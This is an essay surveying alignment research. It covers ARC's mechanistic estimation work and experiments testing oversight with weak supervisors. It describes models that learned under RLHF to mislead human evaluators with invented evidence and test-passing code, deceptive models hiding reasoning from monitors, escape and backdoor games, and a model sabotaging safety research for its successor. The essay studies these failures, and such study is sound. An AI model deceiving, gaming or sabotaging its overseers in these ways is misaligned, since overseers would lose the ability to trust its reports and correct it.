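ARC calls its central conjecture the matching sampling principle (MSP). In its first form, the principle says that for every type of network there is an estimator, an algorithm that takes the network's weights and an explanation and estimates the network's average output. Whatever the weights are, there should be an explanation, not much longer than the list of weights, that lets the estimator meet three requirements for any error tolerance ε:

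- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the squared error that 1/ε² random inputs would give on average.
- It is mechanistic.

If ε is 0.01, for example, the estimator has to be as accurate as 10,000 random runs and take about as long.

A mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure and does not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a rough argument puts a network's average output at 0, and the estimator has no other information about the network. It runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Random sampling would give an estimate of about 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, which is close to 0 unless n is small, because the results change the estimate only for those 100 inputs.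 If the network always outputs 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation for it, but the estimator can't give 1 as its answer without that explanation.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In a personal account of its research that ARC published in June 2026, one of its researchers said that the organisation usually gives a rule instead, which forbids assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. The rule covers the whole network, any part of it and anything built from it. An estimator may still choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as it draws no conclusions about the rest.

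The researcher also described the aim as breaking a network into "pieces that can't conspire against you". A single neuron can't deceive anyone, but many neurons acting together might, so the pieces have to be independent as well as simple. Without a definition, nobody can fully prove or refute the principle, but ARC says its researchers' opinions about particular cases are clear enough to guide their work.

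ARC illustrates why the principle might be true with a circuit that has 100 yes-or-no inputs. By a simple argument, the circuit should output 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference, which is too large to be chance and so must have a cause. Perhaps different parts of the circuit share inputs, which an explanation can include. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify those ten inputs, because the estimator can check the combinations itself.

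If the estimator has time to check only 512 combinations, it assumes that the others split evenly. Its error is then only somewhat smaller than that of 512 random runs. ARC therefore claims only to match sampling in general, but expects to do much better on trained networks because they have more structure.

This first form of the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the network's average output, which the estimator could copy. ARC closed the loophole by dividing the network's input into two parts. The first part, called the context, is chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. The estimator must estimate the average output over all values of the second part, and its error must be small on average over contexts. A short explanation can't list the answers for a vast number of contexts, so it has to describe the network more generally. ARC could not require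 accuracy in every context, because a context might contain an arbitrary program that the explanation could not have covered.

The principle would also be of little use if explanations existed but nobody could find them. In the "train and explain" version, a second algorithm observes the network's training and builds an explanation along the way. Its running time must be at most a constant multiple of the training time. The estimator then has to be accurate on average over the random choices in training as well as over contexts. If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the total computation doubles. ARC called this a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, but a company racing a competitor might disagree.

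### Estimates for random networks

ARC started with networks that have random weights. These networks are untrained, so the estimator needs no explanation of them. Training also starts from random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and each step of training as the inductive step.

The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). It concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The task was to estimate, from the weights of a particular random network, the average value of each output when the inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

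Their method, cumulant propagation, approximates statistics called cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

Averages alone are not enough, as a small example shows. The neurons in the main tests output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, a rule called ReLU. Suppose two such neurons each receive an input drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each neuron's output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. A neuron in the next layer receives twice the first output minus the second.

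- Its input has a mean of 2 × 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.40.
- If the first two neurons are uncorrelated, its input has a variance of 4 × 0.34 + 0.34 = 1.70. For a bell curve with this mean and variance, the average output is about 0.74.
- If the first two neurons have a covariance of 0.1, the variance falls to 1.30 and the average output to about 0.68.

An estimator that ignored the covariance would give 0.74 in both cases. Treating the last neuron's input as a bell curve is also inaccurate here, because only two neurons feed it. The bell curve is a much better approximation in a wide network, where hundreds of neurons feed the last one. Tracking higher-order cumulants reduces the remaining error but takes more computation.

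In a network with n neurons per layer, each run takes about n² operations, so sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. Wu and colleagues proved that the best version of their algorithm takes time of order n/ε², which is n times less. The proof covers networks of fixed depth and applies only when ε² is at most of order 1/n². It also assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial to its input. ReLU is not a polynomial, but the researchers expect that they could extend the proof.

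They tested the algorithm on ReLU networks and used about 17 billion random inputs per network to find the true averages. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Deeper networks were harder for the algorithm.

| Hidden layers, 256 neurons each | Best versions of the algorithm compared with sampling |
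|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

ARC had introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but that version would not have beaten sampling. As a network gets wider, covariances between different neurons shrink but the variance of each neuron does not, so the theoretical analysis showed that statistics involving the same neuron more than once needed extra care. When Wu and colleagues removed this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped falling with width and the algorithm did worse than sampling. ARC says it found these details only because it had set out to beat sampling, which is good evidence that the measurable target was useful.

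The algorithm did especially well on rare events. The researchers changed the last step of the network to output 1 when its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave each method about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. With that much computation, sampling is worse than always guessing zero when an event is rarer than about one in 5,700. The new algorithm's typical error was under 30% even for events a hundred times rarer than that, and it beat every other method they tried until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

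In Wu and Hilton's 2024 tests, a method based on the presumption of independence was worse than importance sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. The new result doesn't overturn that finding, because it concerns untrained networks, while Wu and Hilton used trained language models.

Developers could also train a network by adjusting its weights to lower its estimated error, which is the kind of use Wu and Hilton had in mind. As a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random network with sixteen. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the network stopped being random as it learned.

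The comparisons with sampling measure compute in arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithm is often slower than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise it. The algorithm also does badly on narrow networks, and its error grows with depth, while sampling's does not.

To improve on these results, ARC launched a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, says that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper. According to the blogger jamesrahenry, the task is to estimate the outputs of networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons with limited compute.

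ARC has also tried mechanistic estimation on other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that the method roughly matches or beats sampling at counting the solutions to random logic formulas, but falls behind at estimating the permanent, a quantity calculated here from a grid of random zeros and ones.

### What the plan still lacks

The June 2026 account describes how ARC hopes to use such estimators on a powerful AI. One algorithm would monitor training, detect each structure as it formed and add it to the explanation. The estimator would use the explanation and a description of the inputs the AI will receive to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the AI to lower that estimate. Tests on random networks cover only the estimator, and the other parts of the plan are much less developed.

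The most pressing gap is in handling trained networks. Training can make some higher-order cumulants very important, and an algorithm that keeps only the low-order ones would miss them. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer of weights. For larger networks, it hopes to find a more structured distribution under which the trained weights look like a typical random draw.

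In AlphaZero's case, a short program containing the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed would reproduce the whole network, but running it would take as long as training did. The explanation might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. ARC does not think the idea works exactly as stated. For example, a network could begin by scrambling its own weights, and a short description of the original weights would not describe the scrambled result.

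ARC still has far to go. Wu and colleagues point out that if the general conjecture is true, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. According to the June account, ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving learned structure, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

ARC also needs a way to handle real data, because nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework. ARC would measure that from samples. The researcher thought this was acceptable because training selects a model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has selected the outside world in this way unless someone has tampered with the data. In the easiest case, the inputs come from a bell curve with an unknown mean. The estimator estimates the mean from samples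 and deduces the rest, which gives a smaller error than running the same samples through the network. ARC has spent very little time on harder cases.

The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores an AI's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, though this function can be too slow for everyday use. The researcher called this the most neglected part of ARC's work and favoured an approach similar to ARC's from 2021, in which the AI keeps its user safe and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. The difficulty is rewarding the AI for improving the world rather than for influencing how the user later judges it.

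Mechanistic anomaly detection is the least developed part of ARC's plan. In 2025, ARC planned to use it against models that fool the catastrophe detector. Developers would flag outputs that the detector accepted for an unusual reason and train the model to avoid them as if they were catastrophes. The researcher could not say how this would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. Nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture.

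Anomaly detection is optional in the current plan. But without it, even a perfect estimate of how often the catastrophe detector raises an alarm would leave out every catastrophe that fools the detector.

### Why ARC wants to watch training

The account suggests another way to keep up with a model that knows more than its overseers, starting from a result in cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no one with realistic computing power can learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing the finished network could not reveal the reasons for its behaviour. This obfuscation of programs is separate from the obfuscated arguments that cause trouble in debate.

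ARC's answer is to observe the network as it learns, before anything can be hidden. Whenever the model learned a fact, the explanation would gain it too. If the model later planned to cause harm using chemistry that no person knew, the estimator could take that chemistry into account. People would no longer need to understand everything the model had learned, which would address ARC's 2021 objection that AI assistants might be unable to teach people everything gradient descent had learned. However, an outside auditor who received only the finished weights could not use the method.

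The estimator may also have to accept an explanation it cannot verify. Suppose a training process tries many sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. An algorithm that tracks the training can report the high average, but there may be no short proof of it. ARC estimates that requiring verifiable explanations would multiply the estimator's running time by roughly the number of weights in the network, which would be impractical for large models.

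### From the worst case to the average case

In 2021, Christiano would reject an algorithm if he could tell one plausible story about how it would fail. ARC's guarantees are now mostly about averages. The main version of the matching sampling principle still covers every possible setting of a network's weights, but requires accuracy only on average over contexts. The train-and-explain version also averages over the random choices in training, and the 2026 theorem averages over random networks. A bound on the average error allows the estimator to be badly wrong about some networks, as long as they are rare.

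ARC still hopes to handle difficult cases by turning them into average ones, which means finding a distribution in which a specially selected network would be typical. It also still wants an estimator that a deceptive model could not exploit. Training against the estimate would test this severely, because a model can lower its estimated chance of catastrophe either by becoming safer or by exploiting the estimator's mistakes. Agents exploited frozen reward models this way in 2017. The train-and-explain version is supposed to hold for any training algorithm, but the 2026 theorem covers only untrained networks.

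## Whether laboratory analogies can stand in for superhuman oversight

Researchers cannot yet test oversight on a model that is better than people at everything, so they make the supervisor weaker. Sandwiching uses people who lack expertise, most debate experiments hide a story from the judge, and weak-to-strong experiments replace the person with a small model. In each case the researchers know the right answers, so they can tell whether the method worked. To rely on the method later, developers have to infer that what works with an artificially weak supervisor will also work when the supervisor is human and the model is superhuman.

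If laypeople with an AI assistant trained a model to give medical advice that doctors approve of, that would not show that doctors with the same assistant could supervise a model that knows more medicine than any doctor. The second model might make different kinds of mistakes and might understand its supervisors better than the first did. No one with more expertise than the doctors would be available to check the result.

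### The 2021 exchange between Cotra and MIRI

Yudkowsky raised this difficulty in March 2021, when he and his MIRI colleague Evan Hubinger commented on a draft of Cotra's essay. He thought sandwiching could test an important problem, which is how to use an AI that searches for good outputs without letting it find ones that merely fool the judges. Researchers could try to build a system that does not fool gullible people, then have less gullible people check whether they had succeeded. He thought this check would work only if researchers did not repeat it too often and the system was too weak to fool the second group or anticipate their check.

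Yudkowsky worried mainly about what researchers would conclude from a success. A method might have worked only because the AI could not model human psychology in detail, or because training had not pushed very hard for outputs that judges liked. It might also have worked only because the test resembled the training, whereas a superhuman AI could change its surroundings until they no longer resembled its training. He didn't think these problems made the experiments useless, but he wanted researchers to list the conditions in each experiment that the result might depend on.

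Hubinger doubted that the projects would teach researchers much about alignment. He thought that getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would take a lot of medicine-specific engineering, and he would rather have researchers try to make the model answer honestly. Cotra replied that people trying to make a model honest would probably correct mistakes that anyone could notice, but that the interesting part was getting the model to add something its supervisors did not already know. Hubinger had not considered this and became more sympathetic, though he still hoped for a better way to describe the goal.

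Both MIRI researchers also wanted tools that show how a model reaches its answers, so that supervisors could rely less on judging outputs. Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently capable model to hide its thoughts from such tools. Hubinger agreed that it would be too late once a model was trying to trick the tools, but he hoped to use them earlier, to design training that never produced such a model.

Cotra, Hubinger and Yudkowsky did not expect a worst-case solution to arrive in time. Cotra and Hubinger thought Christiano was probably attempting something impossible, and Yudkowsky ruled out finding a single clean method before it was needed. The three disagreed about which experiments to run and how much to conclude from them.

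### Small models and hidden passages

Burns and colleagues acknowledged two differences between their weak-to-strong experiments and the real problem. One is that a superhuman model trained on human writing will probably be much better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's.

The other disanalogy, which they called pretraining leakage, concerns how the student got its knowledge. GPT-4 learned from human-written text, which almost certainly included simple science questions much like those in the tests, along with good answers. The weak supervisor only had to point the student towards answers that GPT-4 had already seen people give. Nobody has written down superhuman answers, so a superhuman model would have to acquire that knowledge in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, which might make it harder to draw out.

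The experiment in which AlexNet supervised newer image models partly addresses this, because the students were pretrained without labels and still did better than their supervisor. But people recognise objects in photographs easily, so the experiment does not test superhuman knowledge. Both differences probably make the laboratory results look better than they should.

Another weakness of debate experiments that hide a passage is that they test debaters who have information the judge lacks, which Khan and colleagues distinguish from debaters who are more capable than the judge. If the judge hasn't read a detective story, one genuine quotation may settle who stole the necklace. But quoting the faulty line of a mathematical proof doesn't help a judge who has the whole proof and can't follow it. The debater has to break the faulty step into steps the judge can follow, and an obfuscated argument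 prevents this.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* explicitly uses laboratory substitutes for a real capability gap and real misalignment. It hides the story from the judge to create the gap, and it imitates misalignment by making the models argue for the right answer exactly half the time. When Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from weaker judges, debate helped them only slightly or not at all.

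*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) comes closer to the real case. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges had no expertise in those fields, and there was no hidden passage. They chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single consultant made no significant difference. With weighted voting among several judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

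These are real gains, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The judges' disadvantage was also mostly a lack of knowledge, which a debater can supply, so the study is weaker evidence about gaps in reasoning. In a further test, judges read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers count this as evidence that the benefit carries over, but the change was not statistically significant.

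AI judges were a poor substitute for people in this study. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse, falling from 85.3% to 78.9%. An experiment with one AI judge could therefore make debate look better or worse than it would with people.

### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes with the gap in capability. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop another model from getting away with something. They gave each model an Elo rating, the system used in chess, for each role. They then compared these with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply, as a rough measure of general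 ability. If the model under oversight is rated E_H for evading and the overseer is rated E_G for catching it, then

P(oversight succeeds) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. If the model under oversight has a 400-point lead, the overseer succeeds about 9% of the time.

| Game | How oversight fails | Which role gains more from general ability | Estimated success across a 400-point gap in general ability |
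|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers fail to identify the killer among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | The judge picks the wrong answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer misses a hidden flaw in a program | Model under oversight | 10.0% |
| Wargames | An AI escapes from its company in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

These estimates already include any gain from having the overseer work through intermediate models. Success generally falls further as the gap widens. Debate's 51.7% success rate is much higher than the other games' rates, but a judge who guesses is right half the time, so the oversight added almost nothing.

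The figures are also extrapolations. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena, so Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the ratings and extended them to a 400-point gap. They also instructed the models to misbehave, and noted that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. In the programming game, stronger models produced more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. Part of their apparent advantage in evading oversight was therefore better programming. The study is better evidence that the effect of a gap depends on the task than that oversight will succeed 10% of the time.

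### Supervisors who get worse as the model trains

Most of these experiments measure how well a supervisor judges a model that has not been trained on that supervisor's judgements. Training on those judgements may teach a model to exploit the supervisor's mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it.

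The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about stories from QuALITY and another to solve programming problems. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they first watched people check code and found that they usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

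They then asked people to judge answers the model gave before and after this training. Thirty-five people had three minutes for each question about a story, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program. The participants did not know which version of the model had produced an answer.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
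|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people's approval of their answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance. They took slightly longer over the programs after the models' training and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

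The story model learned to defend wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models improved and misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

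Wen and colleagues also tried a probe similar to one that had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model with a planted backdoor, but on their own model it did little better than chance. This result is a reason for caution about experiments that depend on planted errors, including many tests of latent knowledge, because a detector that finds planted deception may miss the kind that arises by accident.

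The study has the usual limits of a laboratory analogy. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, the evaluators worked under time limits and without AI help, and the programming reward was crude. Still, it shows that a supervisor's accuracy before a model is trained can be a poor guide to their accuracy afterwards.

*Super(ficial)-alignment* reports a related problem in weak-to-strong training. Its researchers gave strong models conflicting goals. In every setting they tried, the models made some mistakes on things they knew but their weak supervisors did not, apparently in exchange for more reward on the other goal. These mistakes became more common as the gap in capability widened. Putting a model of intermediate strength between the weak and strong models helped only to a limited extent. The researchers call this behaviour deception, although a training signal that penalises only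 visible mistakes could produce the same pattern without a plan to deceive.

### What a failed experiment can show

A failure in the laboratory can be informative even if a success proves little, because when a method fails in conditions easier than the real problem, there is less reason to expect it to work in harder ones. Both differences that Burns and colleagues listed probably made their task easier, so the poor results in reward modelling strengthen their warning about RLHF. Similarly, if small models can learn by accident to mislead experienced programmers, developers can't assume that more capable models won't.

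An experiment can also fail because of the stand-in rather than the method. Debate did little for some AI judges but helped people, so a team that tested it only on those judges might have abandoned a useful method. In the weak-to-strong experiments, larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions but less of it in chess, so a poor result at one size may not hold at the next. Researchers need to know what caused a failure before they can count it as evidence against a method.

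Researchers can also improve the analogies. Burns and colleagues planned to move from yes-or-no questions to complicated written outputs. They also wanted to test whether a high-scoring reward model would remain reliable when another model was trained against it. That would test one of the conditions Yudkowsky had in mind, that training had not optimized very hard. The debates with human judges and the study of accidental deception similarly each removed an artificial feature of earlier work.

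Even improved experiments need tasks with known answers. Burns and colleagues accepted that good benchmark results would not be enough in high-stakes settings, and that researchers would also have to understand when and why a method works. For example, if researchers knew that a student model succeeds because it already represents the right concept, they could look for that concept in a new model instead of assuming that the old result still applies.

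### Supervising only the next model

The most ambitious reply is that nobody has to supervise a vastly superhuman model directly, because people can align a model they can still check, use it to help align a slightly stronger one, and so on. Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on a version of this argument. Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, debated the argument in 2025 after arguing publicly that alignment was still a hard, unsolved problem.

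A commenter compared the plan to mathematical induction. The commenter considered Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus already well aligned, so it could serve as the base case. Each new model would be weaker than its predecessor for most of its training, so the predecessor could help instil good values early and then preserve them. The commenter cited Anthropic's sandwiching experiment as evidence that each step works. In that experiment, people using an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant alone or people without it.

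Other readers thought that experiment showed instead that people and the assistant were good at different things and could make up for each other's weaknesses. They thought this advantage should shrink once AI is better at everything. One reader had helped repeat the exam-question part of the experiment. In the combined data, participants were significantly less likely to be right when they talked to the assistant for more than one turn. This reader thought some of them had answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the others, which would mean they had mostly not been overseeing it.

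Hubinger agreed that the step-by-step plan was the main hope and had a reasonable chance of working. But he thought AI capabilities were growing exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next would keep widening. Another researcher asked in what units, since an exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chatbot Arena ratings had been rising at a roughly steady rate, and so had an index the researcher had helped build from many benchmarks.

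Hubinger pointed to results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task that an AI can complete half the time. This length had been doubling at regular intervals. The other researcher thought the same results showed a constant gap between old and new models. If the old model can complete a one-hour task half the time, the new model can complete a two-hour task half the time. If someone splits the two-hour task into two one-hour halves, the old model completes both 25% of the time, compared with the new model's 50%. These figures are the same after every doubling. Hubinger replied that not every task can be split like this, and that overseeing a smarter system might be one that can't.

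A constant gap would help the plan but would not be enough, as the formula that Engels and colleagues used shows. Suppose the final model is 400 points ahead of the first trusted one in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to both oversight skill and evasion skill.

- If a model overseeing its equal has even odds, one step across the whole gap succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, but both have to work, so the overall chance falls to 6%.
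- If a model overseeing its equal has odds of ten to one in its favour, one step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps succeed 76% of the time each, which gives 58% overall, and a third step would not improve on this.

Small steps help only if the task favours the overseer. In three of the four games, greater general ability helped overseers more than it helped the models they oversaw, so later steps of the same size would be easier. In the programming game, later steps would be harder.

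This calculation assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, and Hubinger's main worry was that they would not. Even a misaligned model that could not take over the world might help build its successor and align that successor with itself instead of with people. It might do this by sabotaging safety research, perhaps by reversing the results of a few experiments, which might take too little reasoning to leave a trace in its written thoughts. As in an inductive proof, one false step would invalidate everything after it, and the model responsible for checking that step could be the one that had falsified it.

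The commenter expected sabotage to show up in a model's written reasoning or in probes of its internal activity, and thought developers would have plenty of time to use the previous model to examine a suspect one. Another participant argued that careful cross-checking would force a saboteur to reason at length to avoid getting caught. Hubinger was hopeful about such tools, but said Anthropic still relied extensively on people to find alignment problems directly. The commenter accepted this as a fair point against the optimistic view, and thought a proper test of sandwiching would probably have to wait until models were superhuman, unless weaker models could stand in for the people.

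## Compute, employers and incentives

Researchers who test oversight methods on the largest models mostly work at the companies that own those models, while researchers looking for worst-case solutions mostly work elsewhere. Part of the split may therefore come from who had models, computing power and a commercial reason to use them, rather than from disagreement about method. Most of the evidence is testimony from researchers explaining their own career moves and from anonymous employees talking to reporters. The dates of those moves provide a partial check on the researchers' explanations.

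### Why Christiano left OpenAI

Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021. Three months later, in *AMA*, an online question session, he said he had left mainly to work on conceptual and theoretical problems. He wrote that OpenAI "isn't the best for it" for a variety of reasons, which he did not list. He would probably have left sooner if Irving's departure had not put him in charge of the alignment team.

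He later gave TIME a fuller account. His doctorate was in learning theory, and he thought he was best at theory. He had spent four years on experiments mainly to get that kind of work started. Several of the people he worked with then left to found Anthropic, which gave him less reason to stay. He also thought that outside pressure on AI companies would matter, and that some of it should come from people who "aren't seen as lab partisans".

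Lack of access cannot explain his return to theory. He already doubted iterated amplification in early 2018, when he could run experiments at one of the best-equipped companies in the field, and he gave up that access when he left. His testimony does support the weaker claim that companies suit some kinds of research better than others. Asked whether new PhDs should stay in universities, he leaned against it for work on aligning large systems, which he said benefits from "some connection to customers and resources".

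He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do applied work. He thought alignment might fail simply because developers did a poor job under pressure, and that teams with practice on real models were the best protection against this. Those teams would also have to test and adopt any big new ideas that alignment turned out to need.

### Experiments that outsiders could not run

The weak-to-strong experiments required training GPT-4 on a small model's labels. Only OpenAI could do that, because it had not released GPT-4's weights. EleutherAI could check the general effect on smaller open models, but it could not check the large gain from the confidence term, which had appeared with OpenAI's largest student models.

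CriticGPT also depended on access that outsiders lacked. A university group could have hired programmers to write and rate critiques, but it could not have searched ChatGPT's training data for missed errors.

Lack of access limited the scale of outside experiments more than it prevented them. Redwood Research built its tests for measurement tampering without training a frontier model. The New York University group ran debates with human judges, though its ties to Anthropic meant it was not wholly independent of the AI companies.

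### The 20% pledge

Working inside a company did not guarantee computing power either. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. Leike said that most of the company's existing alignment team had joined the Superalignment team, and that 20% was "not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023).

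It was unclear how much of the promised 20% the new team itself would get, because OpenAI called the team its chief bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work who said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the final year.

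About half a dozen people told Kahn the team never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share through the company's quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though it did publish the weak-to-strong paper. Five sources said the team's access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who then returned. Another said the problem had existed from the start.

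All these sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike partly supported their account when he resigned, writing publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A small share in the first year would not have broken a promise to provide most of the computing power in the last year, but OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, before it could receive that later share.

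Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was dissolving their team and merging the team's work into its wider research. The company reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. By August, according to Fortune (2024), the researchers who had left included Collin Burns, who had led the weak-to-strong paper, Jeffrey Wu, who had led the work on summarising books, and John Schulman, one of the company's founders.

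Holmes considered in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* whether safety researchers might do better inside the main research division than apart from it, although he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said after the resignations that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical approaches to future ones.

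That emphasis would suit a company with products to release, but it also follows from OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan, so it is unclear from the statement whether commercial pressure or a view about method mattered more. The reported shortage is more informative because Superalignment's research was experimental. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI was reluctant to spend heavily on preparing for superhuman models even when the researchers used the company's preferred method.

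### ARC's money and people

ARC needed much less to get started. In spring 2021, Christiano was its only researcher. He hoped to hire perhaps two more that year and then double the staff every year or two for a while. He said he would be surprised if he wanted to stop before ARC reached ten people.

Open Philanthropy, Cotra's employer in 2021, recommended a grant to ARC of $1.25 million over two years and another of $265,000. The smaller grant was slightly less than ARC gave away in its 2022 prize contest.

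The Alignment Research Center (ARC) could work on this scale partly because of its method. It says it can rule out most algorithms on paper "without ever implementing them". It can also give parts of its work to people who have no access to a large model. eregis, a physicist who spent two weeks at ARC in 2025, received several small problems that suited a background in statistical physics. He compared ARC to a university computer science laboratory, with regular meetings about obstacles, published papers and a lot of arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. ARC usually hires people after a ten-week research visit, and it looks for mathematicians and theoretical physicists as well as computer scientists.

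The gap between the two approaches' needs may be shrinking. Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and Hilton continued to run research. ARC's researchers were already using AI extensively, and ARC advertised for an engineer to automate as much of its work as possible, a job that includes securing access to models and computing power. If AI systems come to do most of ARC's mathematics, its progress will depend partly on what AI companies sell and at what price, even though its method doesn't require experiments on their largest models.

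### Public money for theory

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a larger source of funding for this kind of research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the fund at more than £27 million, with typical grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Some projects can also get computing power and expert advice. The fund covers computational complexity, game theory and cryptography, which are close to the work on debate and on ARC's explanations. It also covers cognitive science, so it isn't only for theory.

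OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. It described the other backers only as public, philanthropic and industry funders. It said its grant would pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already approved and would not influence how the institute chose them.

In the announcement, OpenAI also described a division of labour much like the one that had developed since 2021. It said companies are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans. It thought these ideas would be especially valuable if the methods companies now rely on stopped working as models improved, and it conceded that in many kinds of research companies "do not retain a comparative advantage". This supports the view that access to models and computing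 power affects who does which research, but OpenAI was explaining why it pays others for work it mostly doesn't do itself.

### What each kind of work rewards

Methods for supervising a model often make it a better product, and RLHF is the clearest example. Companies therefore have a reason to fund this research even if they aren't worried about superhuman AI. The research may also speed up the development of dangerous systems.

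Christiano listed this risk in 2021 when someone asked him to imagine that his research had turned out to be harmful. Developers might need alignment techniques to build any AI with a large effect on the world, or the techniques might make AI profitable enough to encourage more of it. His research might also provide "social cover for irresponsible projects". He thought his research was more likely to do harm in other ways, such as by crowding out better researchers or persuading people of something false. He put faster AI progress last of the five ways he gave.

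He did not think the risk outweighed the benefits, because even if he spent all his time trying to speed up AI, he would be a small part of a huge effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the effort to make it safe. A commenter replied that if safety researchers were right about where AI was heading and most of the field was wrong, they could speed it up far more than one would expect from such a small group. RLHF is some evidence for this objection, because a small group developed it partly for safety and it now helps to train commercial chatbots. It is hard to establish how much sooner those products arrived as a result, since other researchers were also working on learning goals from people.

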